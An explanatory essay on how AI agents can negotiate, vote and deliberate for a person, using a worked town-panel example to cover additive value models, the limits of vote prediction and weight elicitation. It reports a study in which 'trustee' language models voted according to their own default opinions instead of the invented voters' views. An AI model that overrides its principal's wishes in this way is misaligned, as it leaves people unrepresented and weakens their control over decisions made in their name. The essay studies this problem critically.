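# What an AI agent must know about a person to negotiate and deliberate for them

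## Acting for someone in a group decision

People often rely on others to act for them, as when a lawyer negotiates for a client or a member of parliament votes on behalf of constituents. An AI agent that runs on a large language model, a system that learns from text and produces it, can now do some of this work by interviewing a person and then speaking, bargaining or voting for them. To do this well, the agent must learn much more about the person than how they would vote.

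For example, a town panel is planning next year's services and must decide whether to run a bus line to the edge of town, when to open the library at weekends, and what to charge for parking in the centre. Money is short, so the panel must agree on everything at once. Ana has a seat on the panel but cannot attend, so she sends an AI agent. Ana is the *principal*, the person the *agent* acts for. Each matter the panel must decide is an *issue*, and a proposal that settles all the issues is a *package*, such as a weekday bus, Saturday library opening and a parking charge of £2 a day.

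Ana hopes for a daily bus and a library that opens all weekend, and she would accept a £4 parking charge to get them. That is her *target*, but she would accept less. If the panel fails to agree, this year's arrangements carry over: there is no bus, the library opens on Saturdays but not Sundays, and parking is free. Her *reservation value* is the worst deal she would still prefer to that outcome. An agent that mistakes her target for her reservation value will reject deals she would have accepted.

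Agents like the fictional Ana's are already in use. They negotiate supplier contracts for businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), though companies are still working out how much authority to give them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings for 69 employees and closed 186 deals without asking anyone for approval. Agents also represent people in public discussion. Low, Duys and colleagues opened a website where agents deliberate for absent users (*HABERMOLT*, 2026), and Anthis, Burke and colleagues had agents speak for study participants on how to divide an AI safety budget (*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, 2026).

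### Voting, bargaining and deliberating

In the Collège de France lecture series *Collective decisions*, Elster (2009) treated arguing, voting and negotiating as the basic forms of collective decision-making. A representative who is good at one may be unfit for another.

If the chair puts the weekday-bus package to a yes-or-no vote, the agent needs to know only whether Ana prefers it to this year's arrangements. Her opinion of other packages doesn't affect her vote. Nor does the strength of her feeling, so a resident who would be stranded without the bus casts the same vote as one who mildly likes the idea. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, described the same limit in social choice theory, the formal study of how to combine many people's preferences. In its standard version, preferences are purely ordinal, which means they rank the options without showing how strongly a person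 favors one over another.

In bargaining, the members are still deciding what goes into the package. One member offers a daily bus if the library shuts at weekends; another wants free parking to help the shops. The agent has to compare packages that nobody had thought of when Ana gave her instructions, choose where to give way, and recognise when no deal would be better. The intensity of Ana's preferences now matters a great deal, because the usual way to gain in a bargain over several issues is *logrolling*, which means giving way on an issue one cares about less in return for one that matters more. Elster noted that logrolling can bring back some of the intensity that rankings leave out, though it has drawbacks. The agent must also be careful about what it reveals, because if it tells the panel the worst deal Ana would accept, she will probably get that deal.

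Deliberation differs from both because the participants give each other reasons, and the reasons may change what they want. Elster described a stylised version of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that public debate should reshape people's preferences until they agree. He was sympathetic to the view but listed objections to it. It assumes that speakers in a public debate cannot defend a plan merely by saying that it suits them, and that people who keep appealing to the common good eventually come to care about it. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* likewise treats interest-group bargaining as insufficient, because citizens owe one another reasons for the laws they share.

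The premise about coming to care is a claim about the psychology of the person who does the talking, so it fits an agent awkwardly. When Ana's agent talks, Ana hears nothing and her views don't change. Suppose a neighbour tells the panel that a parking charge would fall hardest on carers who drive in every day. Ana might turn against the charge if she heard this. Her agent has to judge whether she would or take the argument back to her. To judge well, it needs to know her reasons as well as her positions. The neighbour's point may well move her if she accepts the charge only because it pays for the bus, but perhaps less so if she wants fewer cars in the centre. Elster added that preferences also shift through conformity, or because people adjust to what they think they can get, and neither of these is persuasion. This complication applies to people and agents alike.

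Most real meetings mix argument, bargaining and voting. A panel may move from one to the next over a couple of hours without anyone announcing the change.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued over how far elected representatives may depart from what their constituents tell them, and the same question applies to Ana's agent. A *delegate* follows the principal's stated wishes, while a *trustee* acts on an independent judgment of what is best.

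Burke made the classic case for the trustee in his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. He told the voters that a representative owes them his judgment and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". He argued that binding instructions fix the conclusion before the discussion starts, so the people who decide are perhaps three hundred miles away from the people who hear the arguments. He contrasted parliament, as a deliberative body, with a congress of ambassadors, in which each agent defends one interest against the rest. This suggests that instructions would suit bargaining better than debate, and Ana's panel involves both. Unlike Burke's representative, an agent can put a new argument to Ana within seconds, so she can keep control without fixing every answer in advance.

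Burke can't be cited to support an agent that overrules Ana for her own good. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, pointed out that Burke thought of an interest as something objective that a town takes part in, such as the trading interest, and almost never spoke of an individual's interest. A member of parliament who followed Burke might overrule Ana for the good of the whole town rather than for hers.

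*Political Representation*, an encyclopedia entry that surveys the debate, names James Madison as the thinker most strongly associated with the delegate side, though he fits it only loosely. In *Federalist Paper #10*, he wrote of "the delegation of the government" to a small number of elected citizens, but he expected those citizens to "refine and enlarge the public views" and to discern their country's true interest, which is not far from Burke's view.

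Pitkin thought both camps were partly right. A representative must really act, and so needs some independence, but the person represented must also in some sense be acting through the representative. *Political Representation* quotes her answer, which is that representatives should serve the principal's interest in a way that responds to the principal's wishes. They don't need instructions for each step, but the principal should have no cause to object to what they do in his name.

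Andrew Rehfeld, whose work is covered in the same entry, found that the words "delegate" and "trustee" combine three separate questions: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgment the representative relies on, and how much the prospect of punishment or reward affects the representative. Ana's agent should aim at her good, within the limits set by the panel's rules and ordinary honesty. It can reasonably rely on its own judgment about tactics and on hers about ends. The prospect of punishment matters little, since Ana can switch the software off after a bad settlement but the settlement will still stand. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, also covered in the entry, described an alternative to policing an agent by sanctions, which is to choose one that already has the principal's objectives and have it explain what it did and why. Whether a software agent has Ana's objectives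 depends largely on what it has learned about her.

An experiment in *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when a model acts as a trustee without much of that knowledge. The researchers wrote profiles of 100 invented American voters with help from GPT-4o, then had four language models, now well behind the current ones, vote on the voters' behalf. As delegates, the models predicted each voter's choice. As trustees, they estimated how a yes and a no would affect the voter's welfare in the short and long term, and the vote went to the option with the higher weighted total.

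On contested questions, giving heavy weight to the long term moved the votes towards the model's default, the answer it gave when it had no voter to represent. GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On questions where experts largely agree, the trustees moved towards the experts, and support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% of the voters to nearly all of them. Fulay and colleagues count this shift towards the experts as a possible benefit of trustees, but every model's default already agreed with the experts on those questions. The trustees may have reasoned well about the voters' interests, or they may have fallen back on the models' own opinions on both kinds of question, and the experiment cannot show which. It also had no real voters who could be asked whether the trustees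 had served them.

A trustee that knows little about Ana may act on its own idea of what is good for her. A strict delegate follows only her stated wishes, which may not cover the packages that come up in bargaining. Both need a fuller account of what Ana wants, in a form they can apply to packages she has never seen.

### Putting a value on a package

The *additive value model* is the simplest such account. For each issue, Ana scores the possible outcomes from 0 for the worst one available to 1 for the best. Each issue also has a weight, which reflects how much she gains when that issue moves from its worst outcome to its best. The agent multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

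u(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ)

Here x is a package and xᵢ is its outcome on issue i. The score for that outcome is vᵢ(xᵢ), the weight of the issue is wᵢ, and u(x) is the value of the whole package to Ana. The weights add up to 1. (The trustees of Fulay and colleagues relied on a sum of this shape, with short-term and long-term welfare in place of the bus and the library.) Ana's numbers might look like this:

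| Issue | Weight | Score 0 | Middle outcome | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus line | 0.6 | No bus | Weekday bus: 0.7 | Daily bus |
| Library | 0.3 | Shut at weekends | Open Saturdays: 0.5 | Open all weekend |
| Parking | 0.1 | £4 a day | £2 a day: 0.5 | Free |

The package with a weekday bus, Saturday opening and a £2 charge is then worth (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.62. Her target, with a daily bus, full weekend opening and a £4 charge, is worth 0.90. If the talks fail, she gets no bus, Saturday opening and free parking, worth 0.25. The worst package that beats this has no bus, full weekend opening and a £4 charge. It is worth 0.30, which is her reservation value. An agent with this table can immediately place any offer between her reservation value and her target.

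The model also needs few numbers. Three issues with three outcomes each make 27 packages, and five numbers cover them all. These are the three middle scores and two of the weights, since the third weight follows from the other two. Ten such issues make 59,049 packages, far too many to show anybody, but the model needs only 19 numbers.

This saving depends on the assumption that Ana can value each issue separately, whatever happens on the others. That assumption can easily fail for town services. Suppose Ana takes the bus to the library. Sunday opening is worth a lot to her if the bus runs on Sundays and almost nothing if it doesn't, so no single weight for the library is right in both cases. The agent can check by asking what parking charge she would accept in return for Sunday opening, first assuming a daily bus and then assuming no bus. If her answer changes, the simple sum is wrong. The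 agent might then treat the bus and the library as one issue with nine combined outcomes, or add a term to the sum for the pair. Either change means asking Ana more questions.

Her agent has to get all these numbers from her somehow, and it needs more than a table of them. It needs her *priorities*, which are the weights. It also needs her *tradeoff willingness*, which is how much of one issue she would give up for a given gain on another. According to the table, she would give up Saturday opening, a loss of 0.15, to turn a weekday bus into a daily one, a gain of 0.18, but only just. The agent could not have worked this out from the weights alone. Finally, it needs her *red lines*, the terms she would refuse whatever the panel offered in return. The sum gives every package a number, so an agent that relies on that number alone will accept any package that clears her reservation value, even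 one that includes a term she would refuse.

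## What predicting a person's votes leaves out

Most agents that researchers have built to represent people in politics have much less information than Ana's table contains. They make a *per-issue vote prediction*, an estimate of which side a person would take on one issue considered alone. These predictions can be quite accurate, and in some settings an agent needs nothing more. But they are not enough for a bargain over several issues, even if all of them are correct.

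### How vote-predicting agents work

The idea of software that votes on a person's behalf predates the language models now used for it. Grandi's *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) proposed "voting avatars", programs that would debate and vote for each citizen. In its example, an avatar learns from a woman's own votes, her emails and conversations in which she corrects its mistakes. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), a book excerpt published by AI Frontiers, describes a similar proxy that would vote without consulting its principal when her past behaviour makes her position clear, and would otherwise ask her.

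Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, worked out a scheme of this kind for people who own shares through a mutual fund. The fund's managers usually vote those shares. When the fund company Vanguard ran a pilot that let small investors pick a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible joined. In the proposed scheme, a language model reads what an investor has said about her preferences and estimates the probability that she would support a proposal:

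P(yᵢₖ = 1 | xᵢ, pₖ)

Here xᵢ is the information about investor i, pₖ is the proposal, and yᵢₖ is 1 if she would approve it and 0 if she would not. The fund then adds up the probabilities, weighting each investor's by the money she has put in. The developers can put the information about her in the model's prompt, the text it reads before answering. They can also *fine-tune* the model, or train it further, on examples of people's choices. Fulay and colleagues offered the scheme as a research agenda and reported no accuracy results for it.

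The probability that a person will vote for a proposal doesn't measure how much they care about it. Suppose a model gives a 99% chance that Ana would vote to repaint the park benches and a 70% chance that she would vote for the bus line. Ana might still give up the repainting to get the bus line.

To score such an agent, researchers usually compare its predictions with votes that the same people have reported. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, define individual accuracy as the share of people whose predicted vote ŷⱼ matches their reported vote yⱼ:

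accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷⱼ = yⱼ]

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, and N is the number of people. Qi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a much smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, predict how respondents to an American election survey had voted for president in 2012, 2016 and 2020. The models received each respondent's race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, and accuracy stayed near 85%. The task was fairly easy because the researchers kept only people who had voted for one of the two main candidates, and ideology alone strongly predicts which one.

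The errors also leaned in one direction within some groups, so the predicted Democratic share of a group's vote could miss the reported share by 10 points or more. Asking a model several times and taking the majority answer didn't correct this, because a model that consistently misjudges a voter makes the same error on every run.

Accuracy was much lower in a Stanford class that Hall, Fleming and Mayhew (2026) describe in *Training AI to Govern for Us*. Thirty students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their answers would serve as a test. They then spent a class session teaching personal agents about their views. The agents, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the students' votes 62% of the time. Two agents matched all ten votes, and thirty people flipping coins would have about a 3% chance of producing even one perfect score. The 62%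 average is harder to interpret, because if most students voted the same way, an agent that always gave the popular answer could beat a coin's 50% without learning anything about its student.

Hall, a political scientist, got a much higher figure in an earlier test, described in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. A model agreed with ISS, a firm that advises investors how to vote, on over 90% of 35 shareholder proposals. But Hall could copy ISS's principles into the instructions, and few people have principles that are as easy to copy. Small changes in the wording of the instructions also noticeably changed the agreement rate.

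A high score also means little unless we know whose votes the agent is matching. *DAO-AI* (2025) evaluates an AI voter for online organisations whose members' voting power depends on the tokens they hold. The score is the share of voting power held by members who voted the same way as the AI. An agent could score very well while voting against nearly everything a particular member wants.

### Choosing between pairs of policies

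An early study of Brazilian voters came closer to measuring priorities, because its data record which of two policies a person preferred. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used choices that volunteers made on a website during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The site took 67 policies from the candidates' programmes, mainly those of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and showed them two at a time. One pair was investment in clean energy and a stronger programme of subsidised pharmacies. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices.

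The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants. Each training example described a participant by age, sex, education, location and political leaning, showed the two policies, and gave the participant's choice. The models then predicted the choices of the other half. LLaMA-2 got 76.7% right, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, Mistral 69.4% and Falcon 69.3%, where guessing would get 50%. The models were given only a description of each new participant, so two people with the same description received the same prediction for every pair of policies. Current models are far more capable, but they would have the same limit in this test.

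Gudiño and colleagues tested whether the models had learned more than party loyalty by comparing them with a "bundle rule", which predicts that left-wing participants always choose policies from Lula's programme and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. For left-wing participants choosing Lula's policies, the rule was right 71% of the time, and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models also predicted between 65% and 77% of choices between two policies from the same candidate's programme, which the rule cannot predict. They had therefore picked up some differences that party orientation doesn't explain.

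All six were more accurate for left-wing participants than for conservatives, and more accurate for graduates than for people without a degree. Some gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies.

The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, alone explained roughly 30% of the variation in how often the full group picked each policy. Adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75%. Mistakes about individuals can cancel out when predictions are added together, but this doesn't help an agent that acts for one person.

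*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reprints the Brazilian study as its first chapter. Gudiño-Rosero treats accurate prediction as a first step, on the view that an agent must represent a citizen's preferences well enough before it can extend that citizen's participation. A later part of the thesis builds agents for Swiss lawmakers from their legislative records and has agents from the same party deliberate. Gudiño-Rosero points out that researchers can check a citizen's agent against what the citizen has said, whereas a party's agent has to bring together the views of members who disagree.

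The Brazilian choices reveal part of each participant's ranking. Someone who picks clean energy over pharmacies prefers it, at least at that moment. But each participant made about 33 choices, out of 2,211 possible pairs, so nobody's ranking is complete. A choice also doesn't show how strongly the person prefers clean energy, or whether they would still pick it over pharmacies and a third policy together. A negotiator needs to know this, because bargains usually involve giving up several things for one, or one for several.

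### The same votes and opposite choices

Suppose Ana's panel takes parking off the agenda and considers a cycle lane instead. It now has three proposals: a bus line, longer library hours and a cycle lane. Ana would vote yes on all of them, and so would her neighbour Ben. An agent that predicted their votes perfectly would hold identical records for the two of them. Yet they value the proposals very differently, as they would show if each had 100 points to divide:

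| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Bus line | 60 | 15 |
| Longer library hours | 30 | 30 |
| Cycle lane | 10 | 55 |
| **Bus line alone** | **60** | **15** |
| **Library hours and cycle lane** | **40** | **85** |

The panel then learns that it can afford either the bus line alone or the other two proposals together. Ana prefers the bus line by 60 to 40, and Ben prefers the other two proposals by 85 to 15. An agent that knows only how they vote has no basis for treating them differently. If it makes the same choice for both, it will choose wrongly for one of them, even though it predicts their votes on single proposals with 100% accuracy.

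It is possible to count how much the votes leave open. Each proposal can pass or fail, which makes eight packages, from nothing at all to all three. Under the additive value model, a yes vote means only that a proposal has some positive weight. Call the weights a, b and c, from largest to smallest. Most of the ranking then follows, from worst to best:

nothing < c < b < (a, and b + c, in either order) < a + c < a + b < a + b + c

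Once the issues are ordered by importance, the only open question is whether the top issue outweighs the other two together, so each order allows two rankings. Three issues can be ordered in six ways, so 6 × 2 = 12 strict rankings (rankings without ties) fit the same three yes votes. Before Ana's votes are known, 96 rankings are possible, 12 for each of the eight patterns of votes. Her three votes narrow the 96 to 12 but don't determine which of the 12 is hers.

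With four proposals the number rises to 336. Suppose first that the weights are a > b > c > d and that b outweighs c and d together. As a grows from just above b, it passes b + d and b + c − d, in an order that depends on the other weights, then b + c, and finally b + c + d. (Once a passes b + c − d, a and d together outweigh b and c together.) At any point, a may have passed none of these values, only b + d, only b + c − d, both of those, those two and b + c, or all four, which makes six rankings.

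If b does not outweigh c and d together, a must also pass c + d, which comes before b + d. Before a reaches b + c, it can be below c + d, between c + d and b + d, or above b + d. In each of these three positions, it may or may not have passed b + c − d, which makes six rankings. The last two steps add two more, for eight. The two cases together give 14 rankings for one order of the issues. Four issues have 24 orders, so there are 14 × 24 = 336 rankings in all. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011), a mathematical study of rankings of this kind, also fixes the order of the items first and accounts for the other orders by multiplying.

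These counts favor vote prediction because they assume that Ana values each proposal separately. Suppose instead that a yes vote means only that she prefers passing that proposal alone to passing nothing. Then passing nothing must rank below passing any one of the three proposals alone. This is true of a quarter of the 40,320 ways to rank eight packages, or 10,080 rankings.

Social choice theorists call preferences without any links between proposals "completely separable", as *de Finetti Lattices and Magog Triangles* (2019) explains. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018) cites a theorem by Hodge and TerHaar that a ranking drawn at random becomes almost certain to be completely non-separable, the opposite extreme, as the number of proposals grows. People don't draw their preferences at random, so the theorem doesn't show how often the additive model fails in practice,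 but it does give an agent a reason to check. Grandi had already noted that voting avatars would face large sets of connected choices and need compact ways to represent what a voter wants.

### Which further votes would help

Whether an agent would learn Ana's priorities from years of her votes, rather than just three, depends on what those votes were about.

More votes on single issues do not help the agent learn how much Ana cares about each one. Any set of positive weights fits any number of yes votes, so another vote for the bus line adds nothing about its weight. A vote for a playground gives the agent a fourth weight to find, which leaves more possible rankings than before. Even after a thousand more yes votes, Ana and Ben could have identical records and still make opposite choices.

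A model trained on many people might do better by using patterns across them. Perhaps people who support every cycling measure on the ballot also tend to put cycling first, in which case Ben's voting history could give the agent a useful first guess at his weights. But the model can learn this pattern only if somebody has already found out, from something other than votes, how much a number of people care about cycling. The guess will also be the same for everyone with the same history and description, including the people it doesn't fit.

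A single vote between the bus line and a package of the other two proposals, however, would distinguish Ana from Ben. Choices between single proposals, like those in the Brazilian data, would also distinguish them, since Ana would pick the bus line over the cycle lane and Ben would not. Enough of these choices would establish the order of the three issues and narrow the twelve rankings to two.

Choices between single proposals could not show which of the two remaining rankings is right. Carla, another neighbour, values the bus line at 45, the library at 30 and the cycle lane at 25. She would answer every such choice exactly as Ana does, yet she prefers the library and cycle lane together to the bus line, by 55 to 45. The agent has to ask about that package directly. It needs at most three questions to put the issues in order and one more to compare the top issue with the other two, so four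 questions are always enough. Three yes-or-no questions would not always be enough, because they allow only eight patterns of answers and there are twelve rankings.

Even a complete ranking doesn't show the agent how much of one proposal a person would trade for another. Dan values the three proposals at 52, 30 and 18, and he ranks all eight packages just as Ana does. Suppose the panel can afford only a weekday bus, which both of them value at 0.7 of the full bus line. Ana would still choose it over the library and cycle lane together, by 42 to 40, but Dan would choose the library and cycle lane, by 48 to 36.4. To tell Ana's and Dan's preferences apart, the agent needs choices in which the amounts vary, such as different timetables or opening hours.

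On some real ballots, people do choose among packages or compete for limited money. In participatory budgeting, residents help decide how to spend part of a public budget, so support for one project can come at the expense of another. *LLM Voting* (2024) compared language models with human voters using data from a participatory budgeting experiment. The models differed from people in how many projects they approved and what they favoured. Giving a model a persona brought its preferences on certain topics closer to people's, but made its votes more self-interested than theirs.

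Voting for a party is also a choice between packages, and websites that advise people on it often ask how much each issue matters to them. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested whether a general-purpose model could do the same job. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate change. Each voter had placed themselves on an 11-point scale for each issue and rated its importance from 1 to 5. The researchers compared Gemini's advice with a formula that resembles the ones such websites use:

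congruenceⱼ = −Σ wᵢ|xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

In this formula, xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is where experts place party j, and wᵢ is the importance rating. A score of zero means complete agreement, and a disagreement counts for more on an issue the voter rates as important. Gemini picked the same party as the formula for just under 70% of voters. It recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. The comparison shows that putting importance ratings into a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will use them as intended, but it can't show whether Gemini was wrong about where the parties stood or gave the issues the wrong weights.

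### Judging an agent by the outcome

A perfect record on single votes can hide all this, so it makes sense to test an agent on the decisions it helps to produce. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) define representation this way in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. A *mechanism*, in their terms, is the procedure that turns what participants say and do into a decision. An agent is a good representative if, when it takes a person's place, the mechanism's outcomes have the same expected value to the participants.

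Jarrett and colleagues considered exact imitation as a standard and found it both too strict and too lax. An agent has no need to copy Ana's turns of phrase if they make no difference to the decision. On the other hand, small departures from what she would have said can build up over several rounds of discussion and lead somewhere else. Their measure therefore compares the results:

max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | π*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] )

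In this expression, π* is how the real participants behave and π̃ is how the group behaves with one or more agents in it. The mechanism is τ, the outcome is ω, and Q gives the value of that outcome to each participant. E is the average over the possible outcomes, and L measures the gap between the two averages. The maximum makes the score the largest gap across all the mechanisms considered. Jarrett and colleagues call this score "representativity", although a lower score is better.

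A high score on single votes is evidence of good representation only for procedures made up of single votes. Suppose the panel votes on only one proposal at a time, with no shared budget. An agent that votes yes on the bus, the library and the cycle lane then represents both Ana and Ben perfectly. If the test also includes a choice between packages, the same agent misrepresents Ana, Ben or both.

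Jarrett and colleagues tried their approach on written discussions among people in the United Kingdom. Groups of three to five gave their opinions on a political question, and an AI mediator drafted a statement meant to win their agreement. Each person wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,332 sessions to write the critique in a person's place, starting from that person's opinion, and tested them on 330 other sessions with different people and questions.

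A separate model then estimated how much each participant would agree with the final statement. Estimated agreement fell little or not at all when the fine-tuned agents wrote the critiques, but it fell significantly when models without the extra training wrote them.

Some of the results depended on how the mediator worked. When the researchers replaced only one person's critique, another model judged the final statements about equally close to the original whichever agent had written the replacement. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. An agent that represents someone poorly can therefore pass a test based on outcomes if the procedure gives that person little weight. The participants themselves did not judge the substituted critiques or the resulting statements. Jarrett and colleagues meant the agents for simulations, not for replacing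 people in real decisions.

### Where vote prediction is enough

An accurate vote prediction is enough for a yes-or-no vote on a fixed proposal, such as the weekday-bus package. Most ballot measures work this way, as AI Frontiers points out, whereas legislators can negotiate, trade and revise a bill before voting on it. Many shareholder votes are also yes-or-no votes on fixed proposals, so the scheme for mutual funds suits its purpose well.

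The agent can handle a series of such votes in the same way, provided that the result of one doesn't affect what is possible or desirable in the next and nobody can trade votes. The Stanford class dropped the second condition a week after its first test. The students' agents voted on three shareholder proposals with fixed wording, but each agent also had 100 tokens and could buy and sell votes. An agent now had reason to sell its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and use the tokens to buy votes on the others.

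One agent did this, though Hall and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been a fluke. Almost none of the agents had information about what their students would fight for or trade away. Many also paid for votes that were already going their way, which is a poor tactic no matter how well an agent knows its student. So a single run with one class can't show how much of the trouble came from agents not knowing their students' priorities.

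## How much each issue matters to the person

Unlike most of the students' agents, Ana's has her priorities to work from: 0.6 for the bus line, 0.3 for the library and 0.1 for parking. But these numbers are easy to misread, and people often give the wrong ones when asked.

Each weight is Ana's gain from an issue's worst available outcome to its best, as a share of the total for all the issues:

wᵢ = Gᵢ / (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ)

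Here Gᵢ is the gain on issue i alone. Ana's weights therefore mean that she values going from no bus to a daily bus twice as much as going from a library closed at weekends to one open all weekend. This includes any value she places on the bus for the sake of neighbours who can't drive.

How much an issue matters to Ana is different from how strongly she holds her view on it. She may be certain that parking should be free but still concede it to get a better bus service. In their survey, Anthis and colleagues asked participants separately how important a topic was, how strong their opinion on it was, and how they would divide the money.

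An agent that learns from conversation may also mistake how often Ana mentions an issue for how much weight it has. She might complain about parking for ten minutes because she got a ticket last week, and mention the bus only once because she thinks its value is obvious. Weight is also different from importance to society. Ana may consider road safety the most serious problem in town, but it should have little weight in this bargain if no package would change it much.

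### Why a weight needs a range

As a statement about weights, "price matters more than speed" has no definite meaning until somebody gives the ranges of price and travel time. A traveller who says it will probably still pay £32 instead of £30 to arrive in two hours instead of six, but may refuse to pay £150 instead of £30 to arrive ten minutes sooner.

If every extra unit on an issue is worth the same, the gain from moving from the worst outcome to the best is Gᵢ = kᵢRᵢ, where kᵢ is the value of one unit and Rᵢ is the distance between the two outcomes, so halving the range halves the gain. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* (1980) criticises several ways of choosing weights for neglecting the link between weights and the value of a unit. Weights chosen without considering this link misstate the trade-offs a person is willing to make.

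Ana's weights would change if the county agreed to pay for a weekday bus whatever the panel decides. The panel would then have to settle only whether the bus also runs at weekends. A weekday bus already scores 0.7 for Ana, so the remaining gain is 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18. The three gains now add up to 0.58, and dividing each by this total gives the new weights:

| Issue | Old gain | Old weight | New gain | New weight |
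|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus line | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Library | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Parking | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Ana hasn't changed her mind about anything, but the library now has the largest weight. An agent that kept the old weight of 0.6 for the bus would let the library close at weekends in return for weekend buses. It would calculate a gain of 0.60 and a loss of 0.30, but Ana would gain only 0.18 and lose 0.30.

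People also adjust their weights too little when the range of possible outcomes on an issue changes. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested this in two experiments. When people rated importance directly, their weights did not respond to the range. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found some adjustment, but less than the theory requires. It averaged 0.34 on an index where 1 means full adjustment.

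Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) offer one explanation in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*. Their two experiments suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind and won't change their weights when the options change in a way that seems accidental. Ana's "the bus matters most" may then be sensible about bus services in general but wrong for this panel. If so, it might help to ask people about the range they naturally have in mind, but von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on such an intuitive range were no better than the others.

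### Four ways to measure weights

*Direct rating* is the quickest method. Ana rates each issue's importance from 0 to 100, and the agent divides each rating by the total. If she gives the bus 90, the library 80 and parking 60, the weights are 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26, which are much more equal than those in her table. She can rate every issue as important because the method never makes her give anything up.

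*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows this crowding in data on 1,396 people who had rated the importance of seven qualities in an AI system's answers, such as factual accuracy and safety, and then scored real answers from 21 models. Average importance was between 86 and 90 for three of the qualities, and 33 people gave all seven the same rating. The list also left out features such as length and formatting, which were at least as closely linked to people's scores as the researchers' text measures of the seven qualities were.

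People who rated a quality as important tended to favour models that other participants saw as strong on it, but they didn't favour answers that scored higher on the text measure for that quality. An agent that takes "I care about accuracy" as an instruction may therefore reward something other than what the person meant.

*Dividing 100 points* among the issues prevents Ana from calling everything important, since each point she gives to parking is one fewer for the bus. The weights are the points divided by 100. She can still ignore the ranges, though, and the result may depend on how the agent draws up the list. If weekday and weekend buses are separate issues, and Ana starts by giving every issue a few points, buses will probably get more in total. The 100 points that Ana and Ben divided earlier had a clear meaning because each proposal had a definite alternative, going without it.

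*Swing weighting* puts the range into the question. The agent asks Ana to imagine the worst outcome on every issue, so that there is no bus, the library is shut at weekends and parking costs £4. It then takes her through these steps:

1. Ana picks the one issue she would most like to move to its best outcome. She picks the bus, and that move, or "swing", gets 100 points.
2. She rates the other swings against it. Opening the library all weekend is worth half as much to her, so it gets 50, and free parking gets 17.
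3. The agent divides by the total of 167, which gives weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

If the county pays for the weekday bus, the imagined starting point changes, and so do Ana's answers. She would now move the library first and give it 100 points, then give 60 to weekend buses and 33 to free parking. Dividing each by the total, 193, gives weights of 0.52, 0.31 and 0.17, as in the table above.

Real people are less exact. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* compared four methods and found that swing weights responded to ranges significantly more than direct ratings did. Weights from trade-off questions, about how much of one issue a person would give up for another, also responded more. But in swing weighting Ana still has to judge a package that nobody has proposed, and her 50 for the library is a rough guess. The agent can check it by asking her to choose between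 two packages. According to her points, she should prefer a daily bus with the library shut and £4 parking to no bus with full weekend opening and free parking, because 100 is more than 50 + 17. If she chooses the other package, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

*Conjoint analysis*, a method from market research, relies on choices like this one and asks for no importance ratings at all. Ana sees pairs of complete packages and picks one from each. The analyst then finds the values that best explain her choices, often with a formula such as:

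P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(u(b) − u(a)))

P is the probability that she picks package a, and u is the value of a package. The closer two packages are in value, the closer the probability is to a half, so the method allows for occasional inconsistent choices. It estimates a separate value, called a *part-worth*, for each outcome. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) describes estimating part-worths for individual consumers as the basic purpose of the method. If Ana's part-worths run from 0 to 3 for the bus, 0 to 1.5 for the library and 0 to 0.5 for parking, the ranges add up to 5, and dividing each range by 5 again gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

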